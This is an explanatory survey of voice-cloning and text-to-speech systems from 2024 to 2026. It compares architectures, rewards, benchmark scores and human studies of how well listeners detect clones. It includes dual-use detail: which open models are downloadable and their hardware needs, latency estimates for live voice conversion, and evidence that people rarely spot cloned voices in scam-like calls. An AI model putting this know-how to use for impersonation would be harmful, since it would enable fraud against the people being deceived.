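Small errors can accumulate when a model generates continuous values instead of codes. Suppose a number in a latent should be 0.50 and the model produces 0.53. If the only permitted values were 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, rounding would remove the error. Without rounding, 0.53 becomes part of the input for the next patch and can cause a larger error there. *FireRedTTS3* (Shen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes how such errors add up until the timbre shifts or the intonation collapses.

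Developers have found several ways to limit this. In JoyAI-Voice 2.0, the summary from the recogniser filters out most acoustic errors before they reach the planner. JD.com also added noise to the latents during training, so the model learned to continue from slightly wrong input. VoxCPM2 rounds each of the 512 numbers in an internal state of its language model to one of nine levels, and a further network restores the detail. Shen and colleagues, at the social media company Xiaohongshu, trained their encoder to produce latents that resemble the output of a network for understanding speech. Each method restores some of the stability of codes without rounding the final sound.

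Xiang and colleagues had several systems read 100 English passages of about two minutes, each in one go. VoxCPM2 had a word error rate of 3.2 percent, while dots.tts, another continuous system, reached 29.2 percent. CosyVoice 3, which uses codes, reached 23.2 percent, so codes alone evidently do not keep a model stable over two minutes.

### Keeping the tokens

Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS is a compromise between discrete tokens and continuous representations. Its language model still predicts tokens, but the flow-matching stage uses the model's hidden states instead. These are the long vectors from which the model calculates the probability of each token. If two tokens are almost equally likely, the hidden state reflects both, information that is lost when the model chooses one. The hidden state also contains information about context and delivery that no single token could hold.

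Xiang and colleagues first trained the two stages separately and then together. Joint training also adjusts the language model to reduce errors in the finished spectrogram, which was impossible when only tokens passed between the stages. The language model continues to learn token prediction, which keeps it stable. *Confucius4-TTS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system from the Chinese company NetEase Youdao that passes on both the tokens and the hidden states.

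Test scores do not show which approach is better. On English, Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS has a higher SIM than JoyAI-Voice 2.0 but a lower one than FireRedTTS3, and both of those models use continuous representations. Xiang and colleagues describe the designs as a set of trade-offs.

### Training on the test scores

Ordinary training teaches a model to reproduce recordings and penalizes errors such as skipped words only indirectly. Reinforcement learning targets these errors. The model speaks the same sentence several times, software scores each version, and training makes the higher-scoring versions more likely.

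JD.com's reward has two parts:

R = λ₁ × R(words) + λ₂ × R(voice)

The word score is higher when a speech recogniser makes fewer errors transcribing the generated speech, and the voice score is the SIM between that speech and the reference clip. To put them on the same scale, the software subtracts the average for that sentence from each score and divides the difference by the standard deviation across the current batch.

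Suppose that version A has no word errors and a SIM of 0.70, and version B has 10 percent errors and a SIM of 0.76. If the standard deviations are 5 points and 0.03, A gets +1 for words and −1 for voice, and B gets the opposite. With weights of 5 for words and 1 for voice, A wins by +4 to −4, and reversing the weights makes B win by the same margin. JD.com weighted words over voice 5 to 1 for the first few hundred steps, then reversed the weights because the word score was fluctuating too much to guide further progress. Many of the practice texts repeated words, phrases or clauses, because repetition often makes a model skip or loop.

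Alibaba first trained the language model, rewarding it for correct words, plausible length, variety and natural pauses, all of which the software could calculate from the tokens without producing any sound. It then trained the flow-matching stage, with rewards for SIM, recognisable words and predicted audio quality. Flow matching normally gives the same result every time it starts from the same noise, so Xiang and colleagues added fresh randomness in the early steps to get different versions to compare.

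Xiang and colleagues found that using these rewards to push the error rate lower consistently made the speech less natural and expressive, so they stopped short of the lowest rate they could reach. ByteDance had noticed the same effect in 2024. *JoyAI-Voice 2.0* reports lower error rates but no listening test of its clones, so it is unclear how much naturalness they lost.

### Clips from telephones and echoing rooms

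Poor-quality reference clips make cloning errors more common, so Xiang and colleagues trained the flow-matching stage to produce clean speech in the same voice from degraded clips. The degradations included background noise, echo, lost data packets, the sound of telephones and laptop microphones, and a hand over the microphone.

For the test, they used 894 real recordings with noise, reverberation or telephone-like sound. The table includes two commercial systems, from the Chinese company MiniMax and the American company ElevenLabs:

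| | Echoing room: WER | Echoing room: SIM | Telephone-like: WER | Telephone-like: SIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS | 0.69% | 0.741 | 1.61% | 0.765 |
| dots.tts | 2.12% | 0.724 | 2.16% | 0.767 |
| MiniMax Speech 2.8 | 0.83% | 0.616 | 1.28% | 0.683 |
| ElevenLabs v3 | 1.75% | 0.415 | 1.67% | 0.471 |
| VoxCPM2, with noise removal | 10.07% | 0.511 | 6.71% | 0.688 |

Most of these systems produced intelligible speech from telephone-like clips. It is harder to judge how well they kept the voice, because SIM compares the clone with the damaged clip, so copying the damage raises the score. In the echoing rooms, dots.tts came close to Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS on SIM, but software that predicts audio quality rated dots.tts 2.89 and Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS 3.93, probably because dots.tts had reproduced the echo. Turning on MiniMax's own noise removal raised predicted quality from 3.07 to 3.34 but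 lowered SIM from 0.616 to 0.565. SIM may have fallen because noise removal took away part of the voice, or only because it took away the echo that the clip and the clone had shared.

### With and without a transcript

VALL-E needed a transcript of the reference clip. Several newer models can work either way. VoxCPM2 can treat the clip purely as a sample of the voice, or it can take the clip and its transcript as the beginning of the recording and continue from there. It can also do both at once. The English results on Seed-TTS-eval were:

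| | WER | SIM |
|---|---|---|
| Clip as a voice sample, no transcript | 1.81% | 0.670 |
| Continuation, with transcript | 1.97% | 0.726 |
| Both | 1.94% | 0.752 |

(The table in *VoxCPM2 Technical Report* appears to have its English and Chinese headings swapped. These figures follow the order in its main results.)

Supplying a transcript, which makes continuation possible, therefore raises the SIM by up to 0.082. This is partly due to the training data. For the mode without a transcript, the developers paired each target with another clip of the same speaker from the same session. Two such clips always differ a little, and the model learned to allow for that. In continuation, the clip and the target come from the same recording, so the model learned to match the clip closely.

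The gain from a transcript depends on the system. In Confucius4-TTS, a transcript raised English SIM only from 0.700 to 0.715, and the word error rate rose from 1.49 to 1.68 percent. In Chinese, SIM hardly changed. The model's speaker encoder was trained together with its language model, which may explain why it loses less similarity without a transcript.

Working without a transcript helps most when the clone has to speak another language. With Japanese clips and Chinese text, Confucius4-TTS, which doesn't use a transcript, got 4.9 percent of characters wrong, while the older CosyVoice 2, which does, got 48.1 percent wrong. But newer systems that use transcripts can also do well, and CosyVoice 3 had an error rate of 6.9 percent or slightly less, depending on its size.

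### Choosing the delivery

A continuation also inherits the mood of the clip, but newer models let the user set the mood separately. In VoxCPM2, the user writes a style description before the text, and the model combines that style with the voice in the clip.

Training a model to follow a description of speaking style is difficult because cheerful speech usually has cheerful words, so the model can predict the style from the text without using the description. The VoxCPM2 developers therefore had the model clone the voice and style of a recording onto unrelated sentences, and added the results to the training data as examples in which only the description indicated the style.

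*PilotTTS* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba's map service Amap, tested how well a cloned voice can express emotion while still matching the speaker. Listeners heard 51 voices in various emotions and counted a sample as a success only if the voice still matched and the emotion was clear. The system succeeded in 88.1 percent of cases across its seven main emotions, with 83.2 percent for fear and 89.0 percent for anger. Crying was harder, at 61.9 percent. The speaker-similarity score, SIM, fell from 0.810 to 0.733 when the emotion control was on. Some of this drop is expected because a real person's voice also changes with emotion.

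Given written instructions, FireRedTTS3 can also change the words in an existing recording, a task Adobe demonstrated with Voco in 2016. In tests with instructions in a fixed format, it replaced the right English words in 75 percent of cases and the right Chinese words in 87 percent.

### Scores from 2024 to 2026

Seed-TTS-eval makes it possible to follow two years of progress on one test. These are the English results, with SIM measured by a version of the network WavLM, as the test prescribes:

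| | Year | WER | SIM | Downloadable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real speech | | 2.14% | 0.730 | |
| Seed-TTS | 2024 | 2.25% | 0.762 | No |
| F5-TTS | 2024 | 2.00% | 0.670 | Yes |
| VoxCPM2 | 2026 | 1.84% | 0.753 | Yes |
| FireRedTTS3 | 2026 | 1.64% | 0.772 | Yes |
| Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS | 2026 | 1.54% | 0.762 | Not announced |
| LongCat-AudioDiT | 2026 | 1.50% | 0.786 | Yes |
| dots.tts | 2026 | 1.30% | 0.771 | Yes |
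| JoyAI-Voice 2.0 | 2026 | 1.27% | 0.739 | Not announced |

Small differences in the table mean little, because papers can report different error rates for the same model. F5-TTS has a word error rate of 1.83 percent both in its own paper and in Xiang and colleagues' comparison, but Fish Audio S2, another downloadable model, has a rate of 0.99 percent in one comparison and 1.79 percent in a second.

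The highest similarity score (SIM) has not risen since 2024. LongCat-AudioDiT, a parallel system from the delivery company Meituan, leads the table with 0.786, but the diffusion-only version of Seed-TTS reached 0.790 in 2024. JoyAI-Voice 2.0, which made SIM part of its reward, scores lower than the standard version of Seed-TTS.

Accuracy did improve, with JoyAI-Voice 2.0 making 44 percent fewer errors than Seed-TTS, but the difference is only one word in a hundred. Every cloning system in the table except Seed-TTS also has a lower error rate than real speech, so further gains on ordinary sentences may only mean that clones are easier than real speech for a recogniser to transcribe. The difficult Chinese sentences in the same test leave more room for improvement. On those, JoyAI-Voice 2.0 had a character error rate of 5.53 percent, compared with 7.59 percent for Seed-TTS, but VoxCPM2 did worse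 than both, at 8.13 percent.

The dots.tts model fits the same pattern. Training after the initial stage lowered its word error rate from 1.80 to 1.30 percent but barely changed its similarity score (SIM), which went from 0.770 to 0.771.

Downloadable models have caught up on this test. In 2024, F5-TTS scored 0.092 below Seed-TTS on similarity, and MaskGCT, the closest open system, scored 0.045 below it. Three downloadable models from 2026 now score above Seed-TTS. Wang and colleagues at NetEase also ran a blind test in which people fluent in the target language ranked clones from six systems. The reference clip was always in another language. Confucius4-TTS, an open model, came first for similarity of timbre in all four language pairs, ahead of the commercial systems MiniMax and ElevenLabs. ElevenLabs did best on pronunciation in Korean and Japanese.

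### What SIM misses

Most of the clones in the table score higher than real speech, as Seed-TTS did in 2024, because they imitate the same clip that SIM compares them with. A score above real speech's 0.730 therefore doesn't mean that a clone sounds more like the person than real recordings of that person do.

Audio processing can also affect SIM. When Xiang and colleagues passed real speech through a vocoder, which converts it to a spectrogram and back, SIM fell from 0.734 to 0.700. The speaker was the same, but the drop was as large as the SIM gap between FireRedTTS3 and JoyAI-Voice 2.0.

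The choice of embedding network matters even more. Xiang and colleagues set scores from WavLM beside scores from another network, ERes2Net, for the same English test:

| | WavLM | ERes2Net |
|---|---|---|
| Real speech | 0.734 | 0.742 |
| LongCat-AudioDiT | 0.786 | 0.771 |
| dots.tts | 0.771 | 0.792 |
| Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS | 0.762 | 0.815 |
| VoxCPM2 | 0.753 | 0.725 |
| CosyVoice 3 | 0.720 | 0.789 |
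| F5-TTS | 0.647 | 0.742 |

LongCat-AudioDiT drops from first place to fourth. VoxCPM2 scores more than 0.1 higher than F5-TTS on WavLM and slightly lower on ERes2Net. F5-TTS scores well below real speech on one network and level with it on the other. Neither ranking is obviously right, so a claim that one of these models copies voices best needs support from listeners.

The network also matters for the unusually high scores in *PilotTTS*. Li and colleagues report a SIM of 0.815 in English and 0.862 in Chinese, and claim a lead of 0.053 and 0.066 over Seed-TTS, but they do not name their embedding network. The figures they list for Seed-TTS and F5-TTS match the WavLM scores in other papers, while their own are close to the ERes2Net scores of Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS, 0.815 and 0.847. They most likely compared scores from two different networks. Until someone measures PilotTTS with WavLM, its reported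 lead is weak evidence that it clones voices more closely than Seed-TTS.

Using SIM as a reward makes it an even less reliable test, because a model can raise its score by reproducing whatever the scoring network responds to, whether or not people can hear it. The YourTTS results had already suggested this in 2021.

Listeners in the VoxCPM2 study disagreed with SIM as well. Fifty people rated clones from five downloadable systems for similarity to the speaker:

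| | Likeness (MOS) | SIM (English) |
|---|---|---|
| VoxCPM2 | 4.74 | 0.753 |
| IndexTTS2 | 4.71 | 0.706 |
| Qwen3-TTS | 4.69 | 0.717 |
| LongCat-AudioDiT | 4.65 | 0.786 |

The system with the highest SIM got the lowest rating. The fifth system, Fish Audio S2, scored 4.69 but has no SIM in the same comparison. The test used only about 100 samples across all its parts, and most of the differences are barely larger than the margin of error of 0.03. Every system scored above 4.6 out of 5, which left little room on the scale for differences to show. Flat SIM scores since 2024 therefore do not rule out an improvement that people can hear.

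### Models anyone can download

VoxCPM2 has the clearest licence terms. Its developers released the model and the code to run and fine-tune it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use and modification. The model has 2 billion parameters, was trained on more than 2 million hours of speech and generates speech in 30 languages.

It needs about 8 gigabytes of memory on an Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card that has 24. It generates ten seconds of speech in 3 seconds with the standard software and in 1.3 seconds with a faster version. The first VoxCPM model, with 0.6 billion parameters, needs about 5 gigabytes.

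FireRedTTS3, PilotTTS and Confucius4-TTS are also available with their code, but the papers do not give a licence or hardware requirements. PilotTTS has a language model of 0.6 billion parameters and a decoder of 0.3 billion, so it should fit on a smaller graphics card than VoxCPM2 needs. The language model in FireRedTTS3 has 1.7 billion parameters, which puts it in roughly the same size class as VoxCPM2. Other downloadable models include Qwen3-TTS, LongCat-AudioDiT, dots.tts and the smaller version of CosyVoice 3. ByteDance has not released Seed-TTS, and MiniMax and ElevenLabs offer their systems as online services.

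Building a new model has also become easier, because a small team can assemble a competitive one largely from parts that others have released. Li and colleagues trained PilotTTS on 200,000 hours of Chinese and English speech, a tenth of what VoxCPM2 used, and still got a lower word error rate in English. They collected recordings from public sources and cleaned them with publicly available tools, which removed noise, compared transcripts from several recognisers, and discarded clips with overlapping speakers or speech that was probably synthetic. They also reused the tokeniser from CosyVoice 3.

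### Streaming and live conversion

Continuous autoregressive models can output audio before they have generated the whole sentence. VoxCPM2 decodes each 160-millisecond patch as soon as it is ready. At the speeds above, a patch takes about 48 milliseconds to generate with the standard software and 21 with the faster version. The first sound takes somewhat longer because the model must first process the text and the reference clip. Parallel systems such as F5-TTS must generate the whole utterance before playback can start.

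Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS is fast because it uses half as many tokens as its predecessor and generates sound in short chunks. JD.com designed JoyAI-Voice 2.0 for a delay measured in milliseconds but gives no figure.

Live voice conversion has stricter limits because it changes a person's voice while they are still talking. The software has to receive part of a sound before it can convert it, and more computing power can't remove that wait. A converter built on Alibaba's tokeniser would collect 80 milliseconds of speech for every token. If it then needed another 20 to 50 milliseconds for processing, as VoxCPM2 does for a patch, the total delay would be at least 100 to 130 milliseconds, before any delay from the microphone or the phone network. This estimate is based on text-to-speech systems, and a real converter may need longer chunks to sound good.

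The parts for such a converter exist. Conversion needs only a tokeniser, a flow-matching stage and a vocoder. In Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS, the tokeniser's encoder and the vocoder do not depend on later sound, and the flow-matching stage works in chunks.

### Cloning in video models

Some AI models generate a video together with its soundtrack, including speech, but do not let the user choose the voice. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models*, from Kandinsky Lab in Moscow, describes how the lab added that choice to an existing model of this type. The software places the latents of the reference clip before those of the new soundtrack, and the model's existing attention mechanism transfers the voice.

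The only new part is one layer that turns a speaker embedding into two sets of numbers, γ and β, and uses them to adjust the audio signal h inside the model:

h → h × (1 + γ) + β

At the start of training, every number in this layer is zero, so γ and β are zero, h stays the same, and the model works exactly as it did before. The developers then fine-tuned the whole model for a fairly short time. The speaker embedding comes from an encoder in Qwen3-TTS, so this project also built on a downloadable cloning model.

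The developers tested 674 sentences in the voices of 30 English speakers. The new model's clones were more similar to the source clip than those of five other systems, as measured by three embedding networks. On one of these, ECAPA-TDNN, it scored 0.766 and the next best system, IndexTTS2, scored 0.695. Its lead over Qwen3-TTS came partly from copying features specific to the clip. When the developers compared the clones with an average of four clips of each speaker, that lead fell from about 0.09 to 0.06 on ECAPA-TDNN, and the larger version of Qwen3-TTS matched the new model on WavLM. The lead over IndexTTS2 did not shrink on either network.

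The model got 5.76 percent of words wrong, compared with 0.74 to 1.14 percent for the dedicated speech systems. It made no errors in 86.6 percent of sentences, and the developers attributed the high average to invented words in short or difficult texts. They did not ask listeners to judge how closely the clones resembled the speakers. Switching off the video part of a smaller version made it about 30 times faster than the full system but somewhat reduced similarity.

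## What listeners can and cannot hear, 2023 to 2026

In developers' parity tests, a dozen or two raters scored single sentences. Independent researchers have tested much larger groups on whether a voice sounds like a real human and whether it sounds like a particular person. The two answers can differ, as ratings of naturalness and likeness do.

### Does it sound like a real human?

Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023), in *Warning*, tested 529 people in English or Mandarin. About half of them heard 20 clips one at a time and judged each as real or fake. They spotted 73 percent of the fakes but called 32 percent of the real clips fake, so they were right 70 percent of the time overall. The other half heard each sentence twice, once spoken by a human and once generated by a computer, and picked out the fake 86 percent of the time. The fakes had audible flaws, but listeners noticed them much more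 easily when they could compare the fake with a real recording, which they can't do on a phone call.

Listeners distinguished real clips from fake ones better as a group than individually. For a randomly chosen pair of one real and one fake clip, individual listeners' confidence scores would rank the two clips correctly about 74 percent of the time, while the average scores of the whole group would do so about 95 percent of the time.

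These fakes came from VITS, the model that YourTTS builds on. For each language, VITS had trained on many recordings of the one woman whose voice it imitated, so the fakes were not zero-shot clones. Mai and colleagues point out that better systems already existed.

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) recorded 220 Americans for *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* and used two of each person's recordings to make a clone with ElevenLabs' instant cloning service. Three hundred listeners then heard clips averaging about five seconds. They recognised 61 percent of the clones as AI and 67 percent of the real voices as real. One listener in five did no better than chance on the clones.

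Listeners were more accurate with longer clips, and with clips of people answering a question instead of reading a sentence aloud. In a follow-up with 30 listeners, median accuracy was 57 percent for read speech and 77 percent for unscripted answers. Barrington and colleagues suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking by asking open questions. That advice may not work against live voice conversion, where a real person supplies the pauses and hesitations.

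Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, tested whether people judge cloned voices to be human more often than real ones, as some studies have found with AI-generated faces. They cloned 40 speakers from the VCTK speech dataset with ElevenLabs, using about four minutes of speech from each. Fifty British listeners found the clones about as convincing as the real voices, calling the clones human 58 percent of the time and the real voices 62 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Before they learned that some voices were artificial, the same listeners had rated the clones as slightly more dominant than the real voices and about as trustworthy.

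Percentages like these mix two things: how well listeners can tell the voices apart, and how readily they answer "human". Psychologists separate the two with a measure called d′ (d-prime):

d′ = z(real voices called human) − z(fakes called human)

Here z converts a percentage into its distance from 50 percent, in standard deviations of a bell curve. For the clones in this test, d′ is z(62%) − z(58%) = 0.305 − 0.202, or about 0.1. A listener who answers "human" equally often to both kinds of voice has a d′ of 0, whether that is 20 percent of the time or 90 percent.

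The same formula puts the other results on a common scale:

| | Fake voices | Fakes called fake | Real voices called real | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mai and colleagues | VITS, trained on the speaker | 73% | 68% | 1.1 |
| Barrington and colleagues | ElevenLabs clones | 61% | 67% | 0.7 |
| Lavan and colleagues | ElevenLabs clones | 42% | 62% | 0.1 |
| Lavan and colleagues | ElevenLabs voices that copy nobody | 59% | 81% | 1.1 |

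Listeners scored lowest in a study of scam calls. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, wrote openings for calls about bank accounts, taxes, lotteries and prizes. Two Americans and two stock voices from the company Play.ht each spoke some of them, in a calm and an urgent version. Twenty-two people heard all 16 clips and answered correctly only 37.5 percent of the time.

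Bhatti and colleagues describe this as worse than guessing, but listeners could also answer "unsure", which the researchers counted as wrong. Someone who chose "unsure" for a quarter of the clips and guessed on the rest would average exactly 37.5 percent. The d′ in this study was close to 0, which is better evidence that the listeners could not tell the voices apart. "Human" was the most common answer for six of the eight AI clips, while "AI" was the most common answer for five of the eight human clips and tied with "human" for a sixth. The study used only two human speakers, both acting out a script, so the results may reflect their performances as much as the AI voices. The study also did not test cloning, because the stock voices did not imitate anyone.

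### Why there is no clean trend line

Accuracy in these studies falls with publication date, from 70 percent in 2023 to 37.5 percent in 2026. The studies differ in too many other ways for this decline to be a reliable measure of improving technology.

The two studies of clones used the same ElevenLabs service and appeared within six months of each other, yet d′ was 0.7 in Barrington and colleagues' study and 0.1 in Lavan and colleagues'. Lavan and colleagues gave the service much more speech to copy. They also removed breaths and background noise from all their recordings, chose human readings without mistakes, and regenerated any clone with an obvious flaw. This left listeners with fewer clues that a voice was cloned or real. Barrington and colleagues kept people's natural hesitations, and the six recordings that every listener classified correctly were all real ones with audible background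 noise, mouth clicks and "ums".

Whether listeners judge a voice to be human also depends on the other voices in the test. Lavan and colleagues played the same 40 real recordings to three groups. The group that also heard artificial voices that didn't copy a real person called 81 percent of the real recordings human. The figure was 62 percent for the group that also heard clones, and 72 percent for the group that heard both kinds. Listeners called 58 percent of the clones human when the only other voices were real, and 70 percent when the test also included the less convincing artificial voices. Changing the other voices can therefore move the score of identical recordings by almost 20 points, which is more than the 12-point difference between the shares of fakes that listeners spotted in the studies by Mai and colleagues and by Barrington and colleagues.

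Better systems have very likely made clones harder to spot. To measure how much harder, researchers would have to play clones from old and new systems to the same listeners in one test, which none of these four studies did.

All four studies probably overstate how well people detect artificial voices in daily life. The listeners knew that some voices were fake, gave the task their full attention, and were played artificial voices about half the time or more. Someone who answers the phone usually has no reason to ask whether the caller is human.

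### Clues and training

Listeners tend to rely on the same clues whether they are right or wrong. In the study by Mai and colleagues, people mentioned pauses, tone and intonation both when they correctly identified a real voice and when they mistook one for a fake. In the scam-call study by Bhatti and colleagues, many listeners took "um", a stumble or an audible breath as proof of a human speaker, but the researchers had written the same fillers and repetitions into the scripts for both the human and the AI voices. The listeners also distrusted very smooth or monotonous voices, so they judged some real people to be AI, and they were often confident in their wrong answers.

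Background noise is another poor guide. Participants mentioned it 79 times in the two experiments by Barrington and colleagues, but the amount of noise in a clip had no measurable effect on their accuracy. The best listeners said they paid more attention to the pace of speech, and less to breathing, than the worst ones did. These self-reports are weak evidence that copying the strategy would help anyone else.

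Short training has helped little. Mai and colleagues played five labelled fakes to half their participants before the test, which raised a confidence-weighted accuracy score by about 4 points. Replaying clips did not help, and people did not improve over the 20 clips. In the scam-call study, the nine of 22 participants who had attended cybersecurity training got 6.4 of 16 clips right on average, compared with 6.0 for the whole group.

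Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, tried a longer session and recorded brain activity with scalp electrodes. Thirty Mandarin speakers judged 297 sentences, a third spoken by three real people and the rest by clones of their voices. The clones came from GPT-SoVITS, an open system, in its ordinary zero-shot mode and after fine-tuning on a story read by each person. The participants then listened to about 12 minutes of stories labelled "human" or "AI" and judged another 297 sentences.

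The average d′ rose from 0.51 to 0.76 for the zero-shot clones and from 0.27 to 0.34 for the fine-tuned ones. Neither gain was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The gain on the zero-shot clones would have been significant without that correction, so the study, with only 30 people, may have been too small to detect a modest benefit. Listeners did clearly become more willing to answer "AI", possibly because the training had shown them that most of the voices were artificial.

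Their brain responses changed as well. Before the training, the way brain activity followed the rise and fall of the sound did not differ reliably between human and cloned speech. Afterwards it did, at delays of about 55, 210 and 455 milliseconds. Yang and colleagues conclude that the hearing system had begun to register differences that the listeners could not yet use. This is interesting but far from settled, because two other analyses of the same brain recordings found no difference between the kinds of speech. The study also had no untrained group, so simply hearing hundreds of sentences might have caused the change.

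Neither experiment included feedback after each answer on whether it was right. Mai and colleagues cite earlier work in which people improved when they could see an automatic detector's verdict, so training with feedback may still be useful.

### Does it sound like this person?

Barrington and colleagues asked another 304 people whether the same person was speaking in two clips with different words. Nobody told them that some of the voices were artificial. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the typical listener answered "same person" about 80 percent of the time.

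Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, ran a much larger test and got a lower figure. They collected 124,876 judgements from 1,290 listeners on the voices of 100 American public figures. The clones came from Sonic 3, a commercial system from the company Cartesia. These are the shares of "same person" answers in the two studies:

| | Barrington and colleagues (median listener) | Tang and Groh (all answers) |
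|---|---|---|
| Two parts of one real recording | Not tested | 91% |
| Two real recordings of one person | 100% | 69% |
| Real recording and clone of the same person | 83% | 59% |
| Real recordings of two people | 11% | 26% |

In the newer study, listeners failed to match two genuine recordings of the same person almost a third of the time, so even a perfect clone would not be expected to score much above 69 percent. The clones in that study look much worse than those in the older one only when their scores are compared without this baseline.

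The choice of recordings probably explains most of this. Tang and Groh took theirs from separate interviews and podcasts, where the same person may have had a different microphone, room and mood. Listeners tend to hear such changes as a change of speaker, as in the 2018 experiment where people sorted clips from a television show. When both clips came from a single recording, 91 percent of answers were "same". Barrington and colleagues had each speaker record every clip through the same web page, probably in one sitting, so a person's clips sounded more alike.

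The clones also had this difference, because Tang and Groh made each clone from one interview and had listeners compare it with another. A faithful clone would therefore also copy the speaker's mood from a different day.

Telling two people apart was also harder in the newer study. Its pairs of different speakers always had the same sex, a similar age and the same broad accent group, such as Southern or New York English. Barrington and colleagues also paired similar voices, using an embedding network to find the closest match, but their listeners confused the speakers less often.

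One way to allow for these differences is to put the clones' scores on a scale where 0 percent is the score for two different people and 100 percent is the score for two real recordings of one person. The clones score (59 − 26) / (69 − 26), or 77 percent, in the newer study and (83 − 11) / (100 − 11), or 81 percent, in the older one. The comparison is rough, because one study reports medians and the other averages, and the cloning systems differ. Still, it suggests that the two studies agree far more closely than the figures of 80 and 59 percent imply, and that a clone loses some of the person's identity but keeps most of what lets strangers match a voice.

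Results also varied widely between clones around the average of 59 percent. In 58 percent of the 400 pairs with a clone, most listeners heard the same person. In 26 percent most heard different people, and the rest were ties. When both recordings were real, most listeners heard different people in 17 percent of pairs. Only about ten people judged each clone, so the result for any single voice is uncertain. Ten listeners made 30 percent of all judgements.

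Tang and Groh used most of their listeners' judgements to study mixtures of two cloned voices. The share of "same person" answers rose gradually as the mixture contained more of the target's voice, from 24 percent with almost none of it to 37 percent at around half and 55 percent for the target's clone alone.

### Listeners and similarity scores

These judgements can also be used to check the similarity scores that developers report. Tang and Groh used 11 networks to calculate the cosine similarity of every pair. The best, Resemblyzer, accounted for 61 percent of the variation that any software could predict, given how much listeners disagree. A network that identifies speakers more accurately does not necessarily match listeners' judgements better. Resemblyzer had an equal error rate of 12 percent on the speakers' true identities, yet it matched listeners as well as networks with error rates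 below 2 percent.

All 11 networks also overrated the similarity of artificial voices. At the same high similarity score, people were less likely to hear "the same person" in a pair with an artificial voice than in a pair of real recordings. A clone that matches real speech on SIM may therefore sound less like the speaker than a real recording does. This finding is limited because most of the artificial voices in the comparison were mixtures of two people, and the 11 networks did not include the version of WavLM that Seed-TTS-eval uses.

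### Familiar voices, telephones and stress

A parent who gets a call from an impostor posing as their son in trouble knows the son's real voice very well, hears the caller over a phone line and may be frightened. Little research on voice clones covers any of these conditions.

In Tang and Groh's study, listeners could say who they thought the first speaker was, but in 78 percent of cases they did not name the right person. Even when they did, they knew the voice from interviews or films, not from years of conversation.

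*Intonation Perception in Real and Synthetic Speech across Varying Familiarity Levels* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the case of a cloned family member. Seventeen people heard the voices of two women they knew and two strangers. They made the right match in 92 percent of pairs of real clips and 85 percent of pairs with a clone. They answered faster when they knew the speaker, but not significantly more accurately. If the result holds, it suggests that knowing someone offers little protection. But this was a pilot study with four speakers, and the familiar women were acquaintances, not close relatives. The researchers also selected the clones with the highest similarity scores, then had phonetics experts choose the best-sounding ones. The clones were made by voice conversion, so they kept the delivery of a human reader.

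An older experiment points the other way. Roswandowitz, Kathiresan and colleagues (2024), in *Cortical-striatal brain network distinguishes deepfake from real speaker identity*, taught 25 people to recognise four men and then asked them to match voices. The listeners were right 87 percent of the time with natural speech and 69 percent with clones. The clones came from a statistical conversion method that predates the neural systems, and they differed measurably from the originals in timbre and speaking rate. The experiment shows that people can use such differences when they exist, but it gives little idea of how they would do with a clone from 2026.

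None of these studies played clones over a real telephone line. Ordinary phone audio cuts off high frequencies and adds distortion, which could hide a clone's flaws but could also remove details that help a relative recognise the real person. It is unknown which effect is stronger. Alibaba's tests don't resolve this, because they used telephone-like recordings to make the clones, and software rather than listeners scored the results.

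The studies above cover stress just as poorly. Bhatti and colleagues used urgent scripts, but their participants knew it was an experiment, could replay each clip once and had nothing to lose. A frightened person might pay less attention to the voice and more to the emergency, but these studies neither confirm nor rule this out.

### Whose voices the systems copy less well

Averages also hide differences between speakers. VALL-E did worse on accented voices in 2023, and *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech and Their Voice Clones* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in three commercial systems. Each system cloned 20 speakers of standard Mandarin and 20 speakers with strong regional accents from about 20 seconds of speech per person, and 67 listeners compared the clones with real recordings of the same sentences.

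Listeners rated clones of accented speakers as less similar to the originals than clones of other speakers. The difference was clear for AnyVoice and MiniMax but not for ElevenLabs, whose clones got lower likeness ratings overall. Listeners also found the clones easier to understand than the real speakers, and this gain was larger for accented speakers. The systems probably moved the accents towards the standard, which made the speech clearer but less like the person. That might be welcome in a navigation app, but not to someone who is losing their voice and wants to preserve it.

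Embedding networks did not detect the loss that listeners notice in clones of accented speakers. In three of the five networks that Yang and colleagues tried, these clones were further from the originals than clones of other speakers were, but the accented speakers' own recordings also differed more from one another. After the researchers adjusted for that variation, the two groups no longer differed. A developer who relied on such scores could therefore overlook the loss.

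The comparison has two weaknesses. The standard and accented voices came from different collections, so differences in recording or speaking style may have contributed to the result. To keep familiarity from affecting the ratings, the researchers also excluded listeners from the accented speakers' own dialect region, who would best know whether a clone had the accent right.

Francis, Netzorg and colleagues (2026), in *No-Shot Text-to-Speech*, studied queer and transgender speakers, whose voices are rare in public speech collections. They compared people who described themselves as not cisgender with a group that they assumed to be mostly cisgender. Sixteen raters scored the likeness of clones from six zero-shot systems on a scale from 0 to 100:

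| | Queer and transgender speakers | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| F5-TTS | 74.7 | 67.8 |
| E2 TTS | 72.1 | 65.2 |
| CosyVoice 2 | 62.6 | 56.1 |
| Zonos | 46.8 | 50.1 |
| XTTS | 42.9 | 55.0 |
| LinaSpeech | 39.9 | 58.9 |

Three systems copied the queer and transgender speakers better, two copied them worse, and the small difference for Zonos was not significant. The gaps were widest for the two systems that did worse. Francis and colleagues suggest that training data may explain these differences. XTTS and LinaSpeech were trained on read-aloud speech, while F5-TTS and E2 TTS were trained on spontaneous speech, which probably includes a wider range of voices. This is plausible, but the systems also differ in many other ways.

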